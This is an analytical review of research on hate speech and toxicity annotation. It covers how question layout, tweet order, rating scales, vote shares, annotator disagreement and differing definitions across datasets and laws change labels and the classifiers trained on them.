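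In both two-question formats, the answer that skips the second question became more common. When the hate speech question came first, a "yes" skipped the offensiveness question, and the share of tweets labelled hate speech rose by about 5 points. When the offensiveness question came first, a "no" skipped the hate speech question, and the share labelled neither offensive nor hateful rose by about 8 points. Survey researchers have found that some people give incorrect answers to avoid follow-up questions, which may have happened here. The second format also fails to record hate speech that an annotator considers too politely worded to be offensive.

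The order of the tweets had a larger effect. Annotators labelled 51 percent of a middle group of tweets as hate speech after reading less hateful ones, but 33 percent after reading more hateful ones. The drift that Hada and colleagues worried about in ratings evidently affects simple categories too.

### Five layouts for 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues followed this up with a larger experiment, which also tested the effect on classifiers. They took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, deliberately including many that the original annotators had disagreed about. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States and randomly assigned each one to one of five screen layouts:

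- **A:** Both labels are on one screen, and annotators tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.
- **B:** Each tweet has two screens, first for hate speech and then for offensive language.
- **C:** Each tweet has the same two screens in the opposite order.
- **D:** Annotators judge up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets again for offensive language.
- **E:** Annotators do the two rounds in the opposite order.

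Three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Kern and colleagues then trained versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. The table gives the models' balanced accuracy on test labels from all five layouts combined. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that a model gets right.

| Layout | Labels: hate speech | Labels: offensive | Accuracy: hate speech | Accuracy: offensive |
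|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| B | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| C | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| D | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| E | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Layout A had the lowest share of both labels. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or they may have overthought the difference because they saw the two labels together. Kern and colleagues can't tell which, and say they should have included a version of A with the options reversed. They suspect A is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

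The experiment varied layout and order, not the number of grades. Every layout recorded the same two yes/no judgments, so the results can't show whether a graded scheme is better than a binary one. But changing the screen alone can move the share of posts labelled hate speech by almost 7 percentage points, so when two schemes produce different shares, the screen may explain some of the difference.

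Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of layouts to see whether individual tweets received the same labels. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech and between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language. Two groups of three people using the same layout would also disagree on many tweets, especially in a sample with so many disputed ones. The paper doesn't include a comparison of such groups, so we can't tell how much the layout contributed to these seemingly low figures.

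Much of the disagreement between layouts seems to have been noise. Predictions about hate speech from the trained models had an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84 between layouts, well above the figures for the labels themselves. Training on thousands of labels probably averaged out many individual quirks.

Models also did not consistently perform better when the training and test labels came from the same layout. If each layout had given annotators a different idea of hate speech, a model trained on layout D should have been best at predicting labels from layout D. The layouts may instead have mainly changed how readily annotators said yes. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks tweets regardless of threshold, supports this explanation. For hate speech, it was between 0.794 and 0.806 for all five sets of training labels.

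The layout of the test labels mattered more. Whichever layout they had been trained on, models predicted hate speech best on test labels from layout A, but they predicted offensive language worse than average on those labels. A developer who changed the test layout could therefore report a different accuracy for the same model. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts within one dataset.

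### Language models on different scales

In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were sensitive to the structure of a labelling task. Later experiments show that they are. These experiments vary the number of response options more directly than the studies with people do, because a model can score the same texts many times at little cost.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score 5,000 online comments for toxicity on 16 scales. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either was centred on 0 or had no negative numbers. Jo and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into thirds, labelled not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. Changing only the number of points moved about 29 percent of the comments to a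 different third.

Part of that comes from how the scales convert to scores. On a five-point scale, "slightly toxic" converts to 0.25 and counts as not toxic. A three-point scale has no such option, so a mildly toxic comment must score either 0 or 0.5, and 0.5 falls in the middle third.

Including negative numbers in the scale had a larger effect, moving about 40 percent of the comments. When decimals were allowed, the models put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the top third of scales centred on 0, but 12 to 22 percent in the top third of scales without negative numbers. The models apparently treated 0 as "not toxic" even though it was the midpoint. Giving them a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

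Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same problem when they compared ten models with human raters on 521 sentences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points (after conversion to a 1–7 scale). A scale from 1 to 7 has as many steps, so the number of options can't explain this. Changing the scale shifted a model's mean toxicity rating by an average of 0.19 points, but by only 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, so for toxicity the choice of numbers seems to matter more than how many there are.

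Across toxicity and a second task on sentiment, the 0–1 and 0–100 scales had a lower average error (0.44 points) than the two seven-step scales (0.55 points). Finer grades may explain the lower error, but some of the gap may be due to the troublesome centred scale, which was one of the two seven-step scales.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that people and models agreed more closely on a 0–5 scale than on a 0–10 or 0–100 scale, averaged over six tasks. For toxicity, they used 25 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of scores match, was 0.86 on the 0–5 scale and 0.83 on the other two. With so few statements, that difference could easily be due to chance. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale did not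 limit them to six answers.

Only *Beyond Keywords* (2025) directly compares two labels with three. It had language models check sentences for ableism towards autistic people and label them "ableist", "not ableist" or "unrelated/needs more context". The models often used the last two interchangeably, and their labels were more consistent across repeated runs when they had only two options. The paper concludes that a binary scheme avoids unnecessary noise. But when two labels are merged, switching between them no longer counts as disagreement, so measured consistency cannot fall. A fairer comparison would count how often the models switched to or from "ableist" under each scheme.

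## Can keeping every annotator's vote stand in for a finer scale?

Even if annotators only answer yes or no, a dataset can hold more than a majority label if it keeps every vote. The post about migrants who "don't want to work" then has a "hateful" vote share of 0.67, which puts it above a post with one "hateful" vote out of three and below a post with three. But a vote share measures how many people object to a text, not how severe it is.

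Suppose ten people rate two posts from 0 to 10, and each would call a post harmful if they rated it 2 or higher. One post is a mildly rude remark, and everyone gives it a 3. The other is a coded call for violence. Three people recognise the code and give it a 9, while the other seven see an innocent phrase and give it a 0.

| | Rude remark | Coded call for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "harmful" votes | 1.0 | 0.3 |
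| Mean rating | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Median rating | 3 | 0 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 9 |

The vote share ranks the posts in the wrong order, and so would a soft label. But the mean and median ratings do too, so a finer scale doesn't help if the dataset keeps only an average.

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings per comment for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They considered both the median and the highest rating as a comment's score. Using the highest rating would catch the coded call for violence, but it would also let a careless click set the score. If 2 percent of ratings were accidental clicks on the top level, about 10 percent of comments with five ratings would have at least one, compared with 87 percent of comments with 100 ratings.

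It is safer to record severity and agreement separately, as *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) does. In that study, 100 people rated each of 150 chatbot prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts designed to be moderately to highly harmful. The scale itself may explain part of this pattern, because ratings can't vary much if their average is close to 0 or 100.

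### When the vote share tracks severity

In the threshold model, where people differ only in their thresholds, the vote share is the share of people whose threshold is below the text's severity. A more severe text can't get fewer votes from the same people, so ranking texts by vote share never reverses their order of severity.

The table gives the expected vote shares for the six invented texts if people's thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

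| Text | Severity | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about asylum housing | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2. Joke about accents | 3 | 0.31 |
| 3. "They don't want to work" | 5 | 0.69 |
| 4. Comparison to vermin | 7 | 0.93 |
| 5. Hope that a hostel burns down | 8 | 0.98 |
| 6. Call to burn it down tonight | 10 | 1.00 |

Texts 2 and 3 are two points apart in severity, as are texts 5 and 6, but the vote shares differ by 0.38 for the first pair and only 0.02 for the second. Ten annotators would all vote "hateful" on text 5 about 79 percent of the time, so it would usually tie with the call to arson. Votes therefore separate texts well near the severity at which people usually start calling a text hateful, but poorly at the severe end.

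Votes carry this information only if annotators sometimes disagree. If every annotator had a threshold of 4, texts 1 and 2 would get no votes and each of the other four would get every vote. Training annotators until they apply a rule identically makes a binary label more reliable but removes the information about severity from the votes.

Random misjudgments can have the same effect on vote shares as differences in thresholds. If everyone had a threshold of 4 but their impressions of each text varied around its true severity with a standard deviation of 2, the expected shares would be the same as in the table. But people must understand the text in the same way, so that their impressions centre on the same value.

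The coded call for violence doesn't meet that condition. Its share of 0.3 is almost the same as that of the joke about accents. Even without coded language, people may weigh different things. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) found that hate speech judgments have several dimensions.

A small number of votes also gives only a rough estimate of the share. If half of all potential annotators would call a text hateful, a panel of ten would give it three or fewer "hateful" votes 17 percent of the time. A panel of three can produce only four different shares.

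### Four answers reduced to a share

The Civil Comments dataset publishes vote shares for about 1.8 million comments from news sites that used a commenting platform of the same name, which closed in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

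According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), the published toxicity score counts "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" as 1 and the other two answers as 0. It averages these values, so a comment that half the raters called "Very Toxic" has the same score as one that half called "Toxic".

A separate score for severe toxicity recovers some of the difference. It appears to be the share of raters who chose "Very Toxic". These two comments are in the copy of the data on Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page:

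| Comment | Toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a group "a bunch of losers" | 0.894 | 0.021 |
| Insults a woman and asks who would read a book by a woman | 0.831 | 0.108 |

The insult about losers has the higher toxicity score, but the sexist comment has the higher score for severe toxicity. The unrounded scores are consistent with 47 raters for the insult, of whom 42 called it toxic and one called it very toxic. For the sexist comment, they are consistent with 65 raters, of whom 54 called it toxic and seven called it very toxic. With so few raters, both differences could be due to chance.

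If the severe score means "Very Toxic", adding the two scores gives the comment's average grade, where "Toxic" counts as 1 and "Very Toxic" as 2. The sexist comment then has a slightly higher average than the other, 0.94 compared with 0.91. Training a classifier on the toxicity score alone discards this information, which the raters had already provided.

*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) labels a comment "toxic" if its score is at least 0.5 and "non-toxic" otherwise, which turns the vote share back into a majority label. Borkan and colleagues count 8 percent of the comments as toxic.

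A classifier trained on vote shares predicts the proportion of people who would object. According to the documentation for Google's Perspective classifiers, quoted in a question on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. A platform that hides the highest-scoring comments first will therefore hide obvious insults before a threat that only some readers recognise.

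Jigsaw later ran a competition that focused directly on severity. Professional raters compared pairs of comments, and competitors built models to rank each pair as the raters had.

### Three ways to train on HateXplain

Researchers can also use the votes to train a classifier, as Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo did for *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. HateXplain has three annotators per post. The researchers trained three versions of BERT and compared them on agreed posts and on the 950 contested test posts, including the 405 split only between hate speech and offensive:

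- **Majority labels:** The training target is the label that most annotators chose.
- **Soft labels:** Two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become targets of 0.67 and 0.33.
- **Separate outputs:** The model has one output for each of the 106 annotators who labelled at least 50 training posts. It learns each person's labels separately, then averages all 106 predictions.

The table shows each model's accuracy against the majority label. The last row shows the average probability each model assigned to its wrong answers on the 405 posts.

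| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Split only between hate speech and offensive | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Contested, majority "offensive" | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

(The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892 posts, but its class totals add up to 1,924, which also fits the accuracy figures better.)

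Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy. This isn't surprising, because a target of 0.67 for hate speech and 0.33 for offensive still gives hate speech the higher probability, so a model that learned it perfectly would give the same answer as one trained on majority labels. Soft labels could still bring the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, which accuracy doesn't measure.

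Separate outputs lowered accuracy on contested posts, mainly because the model rarely classified those labelled offensive correctly. The class totals imply that its accuracy on contested "normal" posts rose from about 57 to 71 percent. The model also averaged its predictions for 106 people, most of whom had never seen the post, while the test label came from only three. The paper acknowledges that averaging can obscure minority views, and suggests letting users choose which annotators' views to weight more heavily.

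The model with separate outputs was less confident in its mistakes than the majority-label model, which had an average confidence of 0.71 in its wrong answers. That is too high for a model that was right on about 60 percent of the 405 posts. But averaging many predictions tends to lower confidence on every post, including those the model gets right. The reported figures cover only mistakes, so we can't tell whether low confidence would be a useful warning.

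### How well could any model do on contested posts?

Part of the drop from 80 to 58 percent comes from the labels rather than the model. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, the third is wrong by the standard used to score the model, so an annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority only 67 percent of the time.

Even a perfect classifier would do worse on contested posts. Suppose there are two labels, and a share p of all potential annotators would call a post hateful. Three random annotators give it two hateful votes with probability 3p²(1 − p) and one with probability 3p(1 − p)². If they split, the chance that the majority says "hateful" is therefore:

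3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

If p is 0.6, a classifier that always gives the more popular answer, "hateful", is right on 60 percent of the items where the three annotators split. On items where all three agree, it is right 77 percent of the time (0.216 / 0.280). The gap is 17 points even though the classifier is always correct about what most people think.

We can't work out the best possible score on HateXplain from these figures, because the dataset has three labels and its posts vary in how much they divide people. The figures do show that having only three votes per post can produce a gap of roughly this size. Collecting many more votes on a sample of contested posts would show how often the original majority matched the view of the wider population.

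### Where did the annotators disagree?

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement is concentrated at the line between hateful and offensive. Annotators disagreed on 68 percent of posts whose majority label was offensive, 51 percent where it was hateful and 36 percent where it was normal. Their main statistical evidence is a chi-square test, which shows that these rates differ by more than chance would explain (χ² = 135.2, p < 0.0001).

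But the test compares classes, not the lines between them. The offensive class has a neighbour on each side, so annotators can disagree about its posts in two ways. If each annotator had a 10 percent chance of moving a post across any neighbouring line, three annotators would disagree on 49 percent of offensive posts and 27 percent of posts in the other two classes, even though both lines are equally difficult.

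The figure of 405 posts is more relevant, but it also needs a comparison. The other 545 contested posts each had at least one "normal" vote, and the paper doesn't report how many were split only between offensive and normal. If more than 405 were, the line between offensive and normal would be the more contested one.

### Were the annotators careless?

Disagreement could also come from annotators who misread posts. HateXplain can be used to check this because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of annotators with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number either highlighted. If one annotator highlights "don't want to work" and another highlights "don't want to work, and we pay", they share four of seven words, for a similarity of 0.57.

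Among the 405 posts, 73 percent of the annotator pairs who chose different labels had a similarity of at least 0.3. Their average similarity was 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, but the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

Agreement on which words to highlight is good evidence against random clicking, since people who weren't reading would seldom pick the same words. But it can't rule out all noise. In a short post with one slur, almost everyone will highlight the slur, and an annotator who is unsure how bad it is might choose a different label another day. Two people can also highlight the same word and understand it differently, for example if only one of them knows that the speaker's community uses it affectionately. In that case, the vote share would not track severity.

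The paper recommends replacing the hateful/offensive distinction with a graded scale, such as 1 to 5, and predicts that this would reduce disagreement and narrow gaps in accuracy, but it doesn't test the prediction. Graded answers would record small differences between annotators as small, but some annotators might still give a coded threat a 1 while others give it a 5.

### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

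Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, checked their annotators' consistency more directly. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1 percent of the comments.

The annotators were 95 to 100 percent accurate on hidden test items with clear answers. They also unknowingly relabelled 96 comments from earlier batches and, on average, gave the same answer 93.4 percent of the time.

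These repeats give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from wavering. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability e, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Three people who share a usual answer will split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is 1.5 times as high. Annotators changed their answers 6.6 percent of the time, so wavering should produce splits on about 10 percent of comments. It can't easily explain splits on 34 percent of comments, although annotators may have remembered some of the repeated comments and so appeared more consistent than they were.

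Annotators might also disagree because some are stricter than others. If that were the only difference between them, the strictest annotator would label as "sexist" every comment that the most lenient one did, and the share of contested comments would equal the difference between their rates of "sexist" labels.

| Dialect | Contested comments | Gap between strictest and most lenient |
|---|---|---|
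| Saudi | 37.8% | 12.5 points |
| Egyptian | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
| Moroccan | 34.8% | 22.1 points |

For Moroccan comments, the gap in strictness and about 10 points of wavering account for nearly all of the disagreement. For Egyptian comments, they account for less than half. The Egyptian annotators marked almost equal numbers of comments as sexist, but often chose different ones. They also agreed with one another most often, so a high level of agreement doesn't guarantee that the remaining split votes track severity. (This is a rough calculation, since the 10 points come from a small set of repeats across all three dialects.)

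As with HateXplain, models made more errors on contested comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic versions of BERT on majority labels and also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a large language model from OpenAI. These models were wrong on 30 to 45 percent of contested comments and 9 to 23 percent of unanimous ones. The researchers point out that a randomly chosen annotator would be wrong on a third of the contested comments by the same standard.

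Some of the models' predictions that were counted as errors may be correct. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had the majority label "not sexist". In 14 of them, one annotator had voted "sexist", so a model that flagged them was wrong by the majority label but matched that annotator's vote.

The study also tested soft labels and separate outputs for each annotator. Neither clearly changed macro-F1, which averaged between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three training methods when the models were trained on one dialect at a time. Separate outputs had clearly lowered performance on contested posts in HateXplain but did not do so here, possibly because each prediction used only the outputs for the three people who had labelled that dialect.

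Bazaid and Zubiaga also measured how far each model's predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the actual share. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The same pattern would appear if a model simply became less certain about every comment.

The models were also poor at identifying which comments were contested. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best Arabic model scored 0.672, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored up to 0.600. A platform therefore could not rely on these models to find the comments that most need a second reader.

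## What do annotation guidelines assume about harm, and whose assumptions are they?

Disagreement between annotators over a comment may be a finding or a mistake, depending on the guidelines they were given. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own view, so disagreement can show that they hold different beliefs. Under prescriptive guidelines, they all apply one definition, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules were unclear.

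A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a platform needs prescriptive ones, because its classifier should apply the platform's policy rather than the annotators' opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets are neither, because their makers don't invite personal views but don't control them either. The labels are therefore unreliable as a survey of opinion or as a record of any one rule.

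To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

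People who received the short definition disagreed as much as people giving their own opinion, and about much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines increased agreement, apparently more by leading people to choose the same posts than by making everyone stricter or more lenient. Agreement and kappa together imply that the rarer answer (presumably "hateful") made up about 21, 20 and 17 percent of answers in the three groups.

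High agreement among annotators doesn't show that a definition is good. If the guidelines left out caste, 20 well-trained annotators would agree that a caste insult is not hate speech. But anyone who read the guidelines could see the omission and object to it, which is harder when the standard exists only in the annotators' heads.

### Where the definitions come from

Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 23 (17 percent) report no definition, 71 (53 percent) borrow one from earlier work and 41 (30 percent) state their own. More than half therefore use a definition written for another purpose, and often for another country or platform. The number of datasets with a definition may also overstate how many are prescriptive because, judging by Röttger and colleagues' experiment, a definition of a sentence or two does little to make annotators apply the same standard.

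Of the definitions in the survey, 60 percent name a basis for hate, such as religion or ethnicity, 47 percent divide hate speech into subtypes and 36 percent refer to intent.

Wang and colleagues doubt that any definition could be complete. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal type", a simplified model that emphasizes what the observer considers important and plays down the rest. For example, researchers who picture hate speech as slurs and threats will tend to miss antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often rely on coded language. Wang and colleagues want dataset makers to write down their assumptions instead of searching for a universal definition.

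### Which groups count

Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on a group, so somebody has to decide which groups qualify. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) used the United Nations definition to label 1,378 clips from Mexican YouTube videos as hate speech, offensive or neither. The definition covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are" and lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and "other identity factor". In one clip, a comedy sketch, builders mock a client's house and tell him he seems too poor to pay for repairs. The definition's open-ended wording let annotators label the clip hate speech, as a possible case of classism.

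Annotators then sorted the hateful clips into three groups: racism and xenophobia; sexism and attacks on LGBTQ+ people; and everything else. The last group was the largest, with 87 of the 202 clips. A researcher studying contempt for the poor would have to watch all 87 to find any examples.

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tweets in 15 African languages, includes politics among the possible targets of hate. Native speakers labeled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and for hateful tweets they also chose one or more targets from ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other". In Tigrinya, 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful tweets have a political target. Most of these would not count as hate speech under the Hateful Memes definition, which leaves out political views, unless they also attacked, say, an ethnic group. *AfriHate*'s list of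 targets has no separate entry for sexual orientation or caste, so attacks on either would go under "other", a category that includes about a third of the hateful tweets in Oromo.

For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) worked with 13 local fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The fact-checkers helped design the labels, then collected and labelled 20,297 passages they came across online. The dataset, XtremeSpeech, has no neutral texts. Its three labels are "derogatory" for uncivil attacks, "exclusionary" for text that calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group, and "dangerous" for text with a reasonable chance of triggering harm.

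The guidelines' list of protected groups includes historically oppressed castes but not politicians, the media or the state. To leave room for political debate, the guidelines give attacks on these unprotected targets the mildest label, "derogatory", unless the attacks imply excluding a vulnerable group. Taken literally, this rule gives a death threat against a politician the same label as an insult.

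Annotators who use the same list of target groups can disagree about whom each group includes. Two Kenyan annotators differed over whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin are ethnic minorities. One said they are, because most other ethnic groups are pitted against them, while the other said they are not, because they are the two most populous groups and are well represented in positions of power. The team added a new target, "large ethnic group", and had the affected passages relabelled.

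### Intent, examples and the order of severity

Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech includes language intended to be derogatory. The UN definition doesn't require intent. The choice matters when writer and reader understand a word differently. Muhammad and colleagues found that the Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. If a northerner uses it in a tweet to greet a southerner, an annotator who goes by intent should label the tweet neutral, while one who goes by its effect on the reader might label it abusive.

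Examples can settle what a definition leaves open. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines hateful tweets as those that promote violence against people, or attack, abuse or threaten them, because of a characteristic such as gender or race. It isn't obvious from that wording whether supporting a political party is such a characteristic, but it evidently is, because one of the paper's examples of a hateful tweet is "Greens are vermin".

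Any scheme with ordered levels also assumes a ranking of harms. Kennedy and colleagues' Measuring Hate Speech project ranks genocidal speech above violence, and violence above dehumanisation. Its raters were all in the United States, and *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) cites American legal scholarship on critical race theory and the First Amendment.

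On that spectrum, a comment's level depends on what it says. In XtremeSpeech, the top level also depends on who says it and to whom. A passage is "dangerous" only if it meets five conditions:

1. It calls for harm.
2. The speaker has a high degree of influence over the audience.
3. The audience has grievances and fears that the speaker can cultivate.
4. The target group is historically disadvantaged and vulnerable to harm.
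5. The speaker has an influential means of spreading the message.

A call to burn down a refugee hostel would fail the second condition if it came from an unknown account with no followers. That condition makes sense if the aim is to predict violence, but annotators then need information that isn't in the text. When Maronikolakis and colleagues checked the labels, the second annotator saw only the passage. The two annotators agreed on 78 percent of derogatory passages, 40 percent of exclusionary ones and 19 percent of dangerous ones. Dangerous passages make up 12 percent of the dataset, so a second annotator who assigned labels at random in the dataset's proportions would have agreed on about 12 percent of them, only slightly less than the actual 19 percent.

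### One post under four sets of guidelines

The table applies the four sets of guidelines to the invented post about migrants who "don't want to work". For each set, it also gives one harm the guidelines can record and one they would miss or obscure. The entries are judgments based on the published definitions, and real annotators might disagree with them.

| Guidelines | The post about migrants | Can record | Would miss or obscure |
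|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Somewhere in the "bias" or "hostility" range | Dehumanisation without slurs | A caste insult that American raters don't recognise |
| *MexHat* | Hate speech, based on nationality | Mockery of the poor | Racism that never names a group |
| *AfriHate* | Hateful, if the annotator sees hatred in it | Attacks on a party's supporters | Homophobia as a separate kind of hate |
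| XtremeSpeech | Derogatory, or exclusionary if it implies that migrants should leave | Caste abuse | The severity of a threat against a politician |

The gap in *MexHat* follows from its definition of "offensive", which covers vulgar or violent content with no explicit target group. In one of the paper's example clips, men talk about two dolls. Someone asks which doll will rob you, and there are remarks about the colours of excrement and God. The joke seems to be about skin colour, but nobody names a race, and the clip is labelled "offensive".

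Some gaps are easier to repair than others. Researchers could find the homophobic tweets in *AfriHate* by rereading only those marked "other". Caste insults would be harder to find in comments rated on the Measuring Hate Speech scale, because a rater who misses the insult gives the same answers as for a harmless comment.

### Who gets to define hate?

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI researchers and practitioners. Most specialised in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, and they either worked on detecting harmful content or built language models and tools. Twelve were academics or students, and others worked for start-ups, moderation vendors or companies such as Meta and TikTok. All had lived in the Global South, though half were at Western institutions at the time.

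A professor in Kenya said, "It matters who is defining hate speech." The professor's team had noticed that people spread ethnic hatred through superlatives and stories of "us" against "them", and designed its guidelines to capture both. Twitter had left such tweets up, so the professor concluded that Twitter defined hate speech differently. But Twitter may have had a suitable definition and failed to apply it. An interviewee who had worked at a social media company recalled that it had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, a shortage that no definition would have made up for.

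A Swahili specialist gave examples of words whose meaning changes between countries. Americans call a friend "dawg", but in Kenya the word is disrespectful. Calling someone fat is body shaming in the United States, but the specialist said people in Africa associate fatness with beauty and wealth. Google's Perspective classifiers missed these differences by "applying American scale".

A doctoral student working on Tamil said that "shuttlecock" is a derogatory name for Muslim women who wear a burqa. The insult is both misogynist and Islamophobic, so a scheme that allows only one target would miss either the misogyny or the Islamophobia. The student's team had feminist activists, gender specialists and survivors of harassment label the data. These annotators recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of the harassment that Indian women face online. The student expected gig workers,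 who are usually men, to rate the same comments as harmless.

These accounts identify harms that an outsider's definition could miss, but Shahid and colleagues collected no labels, so they can't show how often this happens. Most of the interviewees build moderation tools, and only five of the 22 were women.

### Relabelling old posts under new definitions

Researchers could test whether a definition changes a classifier by having the same people label the same posts under two definitions, then training a model on each set of labels. Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, ran a related experiment that changed the test labels but kept the training labels the same.

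Korre took 1,000 posts from existing datasets, including Davidson and colleagues' tweets, TRAC-1 (Facebook posts labelled for aggression) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. American crowd workers relabelled them under definitions of "toxic", "abusive", "offensive" and "hate", and a catch-all that covered any of these. Korre then trained versions of BERT on the original labels and tested them against the new ones. The table shows how accurate the model trained on Davidson and colleagues' hate labels was on other tweets from the same dataset.

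| Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.82 |
| Any of the four | 0.76 |
| Toxic | 0.75 |
| Hate | 0.64 |
| Offensive | 0.64 |
| Abusive | 0.63 |

The "hate" row is the surprising one. Korre gave the workers Davidson and colleagues' own definition of hate speech, yet accuracy fell by 18 points, far more than under the broader definition of toxicity. New annotators and a new question format can evidently change labels as much as a new definition can. (The original workers chose between hate speech, offensive and neither, while Korre's answered yes or no.)

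The broader definitions may have matched the original labels better because they covered more posts. Half of the model's training data was harmful, so the model probably flagged about half of the test posts. If workers using a narrow definition marked far fewer as harmful, accuracy would fall even if they ranked the posts in the same order as the model.

The definitions are hard to compare for two reasons. Workers saw the same examples whichever definition they used, which may have blurred the differences between them. The thesis also describes the relabelling both as five batches for each definition and as 200 posts per definition, so workers may not have applied every definition to the same posts.

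Using the same definition for training and testing doesn't guarantee a better classifier either. On TRAC-1's original aggression labels, the model trained on TRAC-1 had an accuracy of 0.68, while the model trained on Wikipedia toxicity labels reached 0.81. TRAC-1 separates overt from covert aggression, and Korre suggests that its covert examples are hard to learn from.

### The law as a guideline

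National laws seem like a natural source of prescriptive guidelines because they are detailed and reflect a country's decision about what to prohibit. Korre had three people with training in law or criminology judge 100 tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. All 100 were labelled "hateful" in the SemEval-2019 dataset on immigrants and women. The judges reported spending about 10 hours on the task, including three hours studying the laws.

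| Law | All three say prosecutable | Two say so | One says so | None | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

By majority vote, only 19 to 25 of the 100 hateful tweets would be open to prosecution. The main criterion was whether a tweet incites violence because of a social or minority characteristic, a much higher threshold than the dataset's.

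Although the totals are similar, the laws appear to cover different tweets. According to Korre, the Italian law does not deal with gender, so many tweets about women fall outside it. British law covered many tweets about immigrants that the judges considered lawful in Greece and Italy. The thesis gives no breakdown by target, so we can't tell how large these differences are.

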